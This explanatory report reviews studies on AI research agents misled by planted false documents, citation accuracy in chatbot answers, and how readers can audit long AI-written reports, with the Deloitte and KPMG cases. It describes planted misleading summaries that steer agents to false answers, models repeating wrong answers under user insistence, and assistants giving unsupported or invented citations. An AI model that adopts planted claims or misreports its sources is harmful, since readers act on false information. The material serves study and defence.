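Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every planted document. The researchers kept a document only if all five classified it as misleading, and rewrote any that a model accepted. Three of the five models also ran the research agents. Although these three had classified every one of the final documents as misleading, the agents running on them endorsed the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports in the main comparison.

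The researchers had rewritten the documents that fooled any of the five checkers, so the checkers' perfect record isn't a real detection rate. The checkers also had instructions to be skeptical and to reject claims they couldn't corroborate, which could make them reject many obscure but accurate documents. The study doesn't report how often they would have rejected a true document.

Still, the contrast suggests that the agents often failed because nothing required them to ask whether a document was true. It makes sense to ask this as a separate task when a document first enters the agent's notes, before the agent combines it with other material. By the time the writer starts, a false figure may be just another line in a summary. The timing results are a reason to check documents that arrive late especially carefully, or to require another search whenever a new document changes the conclusion.

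The researchers also recommend checking throughout the process, but they tested only an instruction at the start and a correction at the end. Checking every page would take a lot of resources, so a practical system would probably check only the claims that the main conclusion depends on.

### A ready-made answer against scattered evidence

*DRNOISE* (2026) gives more detail on what goes wrong during the search. Each of its 100 tasks requires an agent to combine several records to work out the answer. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The collection contains two separate sets of records that lead to the right supplier, but no document names it as the answer. Each task also has a second version, in which the researchers add one ordinary-looking summary that gives the wrong answer.

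| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer, among tasks it had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

In one set of runs that the researchers examined more closely, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, even when the false summary was present. But with the summary present, it searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. The summary seems to have often led it to stop searching.

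A simple model shows how damaging this can be. Suppose that disproving the summary takes m more steps, and that the agent stops with probability s before each one. If it believes the summary whenever it stops early, the probability of a false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

With five steps and a 20% chance of stopping before each, the agent would fail about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), even if it never misread the evidence. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using it.

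Changing GPT-5.4's instructions or its access to evidence made a large difference:

| Set-up, with the false summary present | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 12 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records | 64 to 67 |
| One set of records replaced by a report stating the true answer | 63 |
| All the relevant records supplied, with no searching | 91 |

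The jump from 12 to 91 suggests GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict once it had all the evidence. The more specific instructions worked well partly because the people who wrote them knew what kind of false document to expect. The tasks are also unusually hard because only the false answer is stated outright. On the open web, an accurate page will often state the true answer just as directly.

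GPT-5.4 often adopted the false answer even when the source looked unreliable. Among the tasks it had originally got right, it switched to the false answer in 84.0% when the false summary looked like a trade publication, 82.7% when it looked like an official audit, and 54.3% when it looked like a hesitant, anonymous forum post. The benchmark scores only the answers, so it doesn't show how often the agents cited the false summary.

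### Errors that survive the right evidence

An agent may also keep a false claim after seeing the evidence against it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested four open models on questions that each had first answered wrongly from memory. They then gave the model passages containing the right answer. Some conversations also included the model's earlier wrong answer, either as a confident statement by the assistant or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. The models did not search, and the passages for a given question were the same each time.

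| Model | Correct with no earlier answer shown | With its confident earlier answer | With a user insisting on that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models almost always corrected themselves when they saw their own earlier answer. Nemotron repeated its wrong answer in 27.5% of these cases, and in 49.1% when the user insisted. When gpt-oss lost accuracy because the user insisted, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The passages always contained the right answer but may not have included every step needed to establish it, so some failures may reflect incomplete evidence.

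Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves on about 25 questions. When the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer.

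In a separate test on 100 questions, the agents found more of the right pages when they saw 20 search results at a time instead of five, but their accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

An editor who finds a false claim should therefore give the agent the passage that contradicts it, not just a link or a request to search again. Starting a new conversation without the original claim may also help, since all but one of the models did at least slightly better without their earlier answer, and Nemotron did much better. The editor still has to read the new version, because a model can repeat the error even when given the right passage.

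## Deciding how far to trust a long report

Few readers can check every claim in a long report this carefully. Most have to choose which claims to check and how many errors to tolerate, and both choices depend on how much harm an error would do them.

### What each mismatch costs

A true claim with a bad citation mostly wastes the reader's time. A reader who wants to confirm that the Vellan Dam opened in 1962 follows the link, finds a page about fishing rights, and then has to search for the page the agent should have cited. Journalists checked chatbots' answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Their feedback suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence harder to find. Readers who drop the claim instead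 of checking it save time but lose correct information, just as withholding unsupported answers in *PageRecall* removed many correct ones.

A false claim with a good citation takes no effort to check, because the cited source seems to confirm it. The harm comes when someone acts on the claim. For example, a river authority that accepted the one-sided claim about the Vellan Dam's effect on trout might spend years restocking a river that never lost any fish.

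It is also hard to tell from the writing that a source is poor. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a referendum. The web-search answers were often fluent and on topic, but expert reviewers objected to a cited source in more than a third of those they examined, usually because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant.

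Truth checks are slow, so they should go first to the claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

### How often readers open citations

Most readers of AI answers don't open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with a Google AI Overview. The researchers probably missed some clicks, because they collected the Overviews a month later, in April, and counted only the first three sources in each. But even if people clicked several times as often, they would still have left nearly all the sources unopened.

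Citations nonetheless make people trust an answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, while others saw random ones taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

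Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation number revealed the source's address. They had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked. People may check because they already have doubts, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Everyone saw text from Google's AI Overviews with or without reference links, some of which were broken or invented. Links increased both trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. When the researchers analyzed the nine topics separately, the effect on trust and sharing was statistically significant for only three. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking.

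People may not open sources even when they are explicitly asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. For every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of the references, yet their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Academic reviewers may not be much more thorough. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't thoroughly check references.

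There is also evidence that citations can help people judge answers correctly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that show the steps and results of a data analysis. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. It also describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which clickable web sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

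The way a report presents its evidence may explain part of the difference. A reader can see an analysis step beside the claim immediately, but has to open a link and search the page. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was built into the answer, for example behind a dropdown button. Readers might therefore check more claims if an agent printed the supporting passage beside each one instead of giving only a link. The experiments on trust described here used short answers, so this remains to be tested on long reports.

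### Accuracy and sourcing in news answers

Readers who don't open the links may still judge an answer by how well sourced it looks. The EBU and BBC study suggests that appearance is a poor guide to accuracy.

In the study, 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025, and the journalists didn't know which assistant had written them. They rated factual accuracy and sourcing separately. A significant accuracy problem was one that could materially mislead a reader. Significant sourcing problems included answers with no direct links and sources that didn't support the claims.

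| Assistant | Significant factual errors | Significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 94 of 675 (14%) | 483 of 675 (72%) |
| Perplexity | 111 of 681 (16%) | 101 of 681 (15%) |
| Copilot | 124 of 675 (18%) | 104 of 675 (15%) |
| ChatGPT | 135 of 678 (20%) | 160 of 678 (24%) |

Gemini had the fewest answers with significant factual errors but by far the worst sourcing. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 483 of its answers, and at most 94 of those also had a significant factual error, so at least 389 (58% of all its answers) had a significant sourcing problem without a significant factual error. When the study also counted inaccurate quotations, the four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22% of answers.

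Gemini gave no direct source in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as attributing information to a broadcaster without linking to it. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they asked each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Other answers had many links that didn't support their claims. Evaluators at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations".

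The companies have since replaced these models, and the broadcasters have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their content. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six newer models and also found no clear link between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (84.7% of the time) but ranked third in accuracy (93.7%). GPT-5 ranked second in how often it cited sources (97.8%) and fifth in accuracy (85.0%). The correlation across the models was 0.31, but six models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

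### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate leaves few long reports free of errors. If each claim has a probability p of being sound, and errors are independent, a report of n claims has no errors with probability

pⁿ

If each of a report's 100 claims independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The average report would contain five errors. For an even chance of no errors, each claim would need about a 99.3% chance of being sound.

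Errors in real reports are often not independent. One bad source can spoil every claim that relies on it, and a numbering mistake can shift a whole run of citations. Suppose that claims come in groups that are either entirely sound or entirely bad, and that each group has a 5% chance of being bad. The average stays at five errors per 100 claims, but they fall on fewer reports:

| Claims in each group | Reports with no errors | Average errors in the remaining reports |
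|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.6% | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 8 |
| 20 | 77% | 22 |

When errors cluster, a report is more likely to have none, but a report with errors tends to have more of them. A reader who finds one error should therefore check the other claims that use the same source or come from the same part of the report.

Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, show how errors add up in practice. DealsFlow is a system that reads start-ups' pitch documents, searches for outside evidence and writes cited reports for a UK investment fund. Two reviewers opened the source for each of the 240 cited claims in 20 reports and rated its support:

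| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | 202 (84.2%) |
| Partly supported | 22 (9.2%) |
| Not supported | 10 (4.2%) |
| Source not accessible | 6 (2.5%) |

Although 84.2% of the claims had full support, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The analysts made 29 corrections. They toned down 12 overstated or partly supported claims, removed or replaced 8 unsupported ones, added 6 missing issues and repaired 3 citations.

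These corrections show little sign of clustering. If all 29 had fallen on the 20 reports at random, each report would have had a (19/20)²⁹, or about 23%, chance of needing none, so four or five reports would have needed no correction on average. The actual number was six, but a sample of 20 reports is too small to rule out moderate clustering.

The reviewers checked whether sources supported the claims, so the 84.2% is not the share of claims that are true. They also found nine important issues that the reports didn't mention. Both reviewers worked with the fund manager, which co-owns the software, so their ratings weren't independent. Their first ratings agreed on 92.9% of the claims.

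The reports still saved time. Analysts spent an average of 18.9 minutes on each application with DealsFlow, compared with 44.7 minutes without it. They spent half of the 18.9 minutes verifying sources and correcting errors.

### An audit for a report of 120 claims

A reader can't reasonably expect a long report to be free of errors, but can find out whether the conclusion is sound and roughly how many errors remain elsewhere. For a report of 120 claims, a practical audit has five steps:

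1. List all the claims, including uncited ones and inferences that combine several sources.
2. Mark every claim that the main conclusion depends on, by asking whether the conclusion would change if the claim were false. Suppose there are 20.
3. Run a support check and a truth check on each of the 20, leaving the cited page and any copies of it out of the truth check.
4. Use a random number generator to choose 30 of the other 100 claims, and run the same two checks on them.
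5. Count support failures and truth failures separately, and keep a third count of claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that the effort academic reviewers put into a citation depends partly on how important they consider it. A random sample also covers the claims that a reader would otherwise skip. Looking for suspicious claims is a good way to find more errors, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common errors are.

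#### What a clean sample rules out

If none of the 30 sampled claims fails, the failure rate could still be about 10%. A sample of 30 would miss every bad claim 4% of the time if 10% of claims were bad (0.9³⁰). The exact limit, p, at 95% confidence comes from solving

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 9.5%. This is close to the "rule of three", a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of claims checked. To bring the limit down to 5%, the reader would need to check 59 claims without finding a failure.

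The limit is slightly lower for this report, because the reader has checked 30 of only 100 remaining claims. A clean sample rules out nine or more bad claims among the 100, but not eight. This limit holds even if the errors are clustered, provided the reader picks claims individually. Checking 30 consecutive claims could easily miss a cluster elsewhere in the report.

A small sample is also likely to miss an isolated error. If 5 of the 100 claims are bad, the sample has an 84% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is bad, the chance is 30%, so the claims behind the conclusion all need checking.

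These limits hold only if the checker recognizes every bad claim, and even the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many planted errors. If a checker who catches 70% of bad claims finds none in a sample of 30, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 9.5% to 13.6% (9.5 / 0.7).

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises checking every reference from a general chatbot, but only a stratified sample of 25% when a research tool extracts facts directly from papers. The number of claims checked matters more than the percentage, though. In a report of 120 claims, 25% is also 30 claims, but in a report of 20 it is only 5, and if all 5 pass, 8 of the 20 claims could still be bad.

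#### How long it takes

The DealsFlow analysts spent 7 minutes per report verifying sources, or about 35 seconds for each cited claim. At that speed, checking whether the sources support 50 claims would take about half an hour. Checking whether claims are true can take much longer. At *DeepFact*'s average of roughly 25 minutes per claim, the 20 claims behind the conclusion would take more than eight hours. *DeepFact*'s claims came from specialist research, so simple dates or prices should be much quicker to check. A reader with less time should finish the important claims before starting on the sample.

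### When to repair, remove or reject

For each claim, the two checks usually point to a clear remedy:

| What the checks find | What to do |
|---|---|
| True, but the citation doesn't support it | Replace the citation with the source that confirmed the claim |
| True in part, but overstated | Narrow the claim to what the evidence shows |
| False, but its source supports it | Correct or remove the claim, then check everything else that relies on that source |
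| False and unsupported | Correct or remove the claim, then check the claims around it |
| Not settled by the evidence | Remove the claim or mark it as unconfirmed |

If a report's conclusion depends on a claim that turns out to be false, the reader has to check whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion, and reject the report if it doesn't. If the claim is unsettled, the conclusion may only need to be more cautious.

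The random sample shows whether to trust the claims that nobody has checked:

| False claims among the 30 | Estimated false claims among the 70 unchecked | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 23.9% |

If the sample contains one false claim, it's reasonable to fix it, check the related claims and keep the report for most purposes. If it contains two or more, there are probably about five or more false claims in the rest of the report, so the reader should check all 70 claims or reject the report, whichever takes less work. These thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a medical guideline needs stricter ones than a background memo.

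Readers can be more tolerant of bad citations when the claims are true. If 8 of the 30 citations fail but all 30 claims are true, the reader can send the report back for new citations without discarding its findings. Invented sources are more serious than misplaced links, because they suggest that nobody checked the references before publication. Readers need to verify any claim that relies on an invented source before using it.

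### Invented references at Deloitte, false case studies at KPMG

Two consulting reports show why it matters whether the references or the findings are wrong.

Deloitte Australia wrote a 237-page report for the country's employment department under a A$440,000 contract and published it in July 2025. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that it contained three academic references that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem through an invented book, which Rudge had never heard of and thought sounded "preposterous" (Fortune, 2025).

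Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and issued a corrected version of the report that disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI. It deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list. It maintained that the changes didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations, according to a later Fortune (2025) article.

That could be true, but correcting the references doesn't test the findings, and the company that wrote the report isn't an independent judge of them. The false quotation was also more than a bad reference, because the court never used those words. A reader auditing the report would need to check every finding that relied on the deleted sources or the quotation, and could keep those that other evidence confirmed.

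KPMG's case involved false findings as well. In October 2025, the firm published a report on the use of AI agents in business. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published an investigation of the report in June 2026. Only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026).

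The other 40 may include garbled references to real articles, even though GPTZero considered their titles fake, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the problem more cautiously as citations with flawed details, and notes that the extent of AI's role in the report remains unconfirmed.

Separately, UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said the report's case studies made untrue or misleading claims about their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* notes that the Financial Times verified the errors. New references couldn't have corrected these claims, and KPMG withdrew the report.

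GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that errors like these spread because people and AI systems treat reports from large consulting firms as credible. A research agent could repeat KPMG's claim about UBS with an accurate citation, and a reader would need evidence from UBS itself to discover the error.
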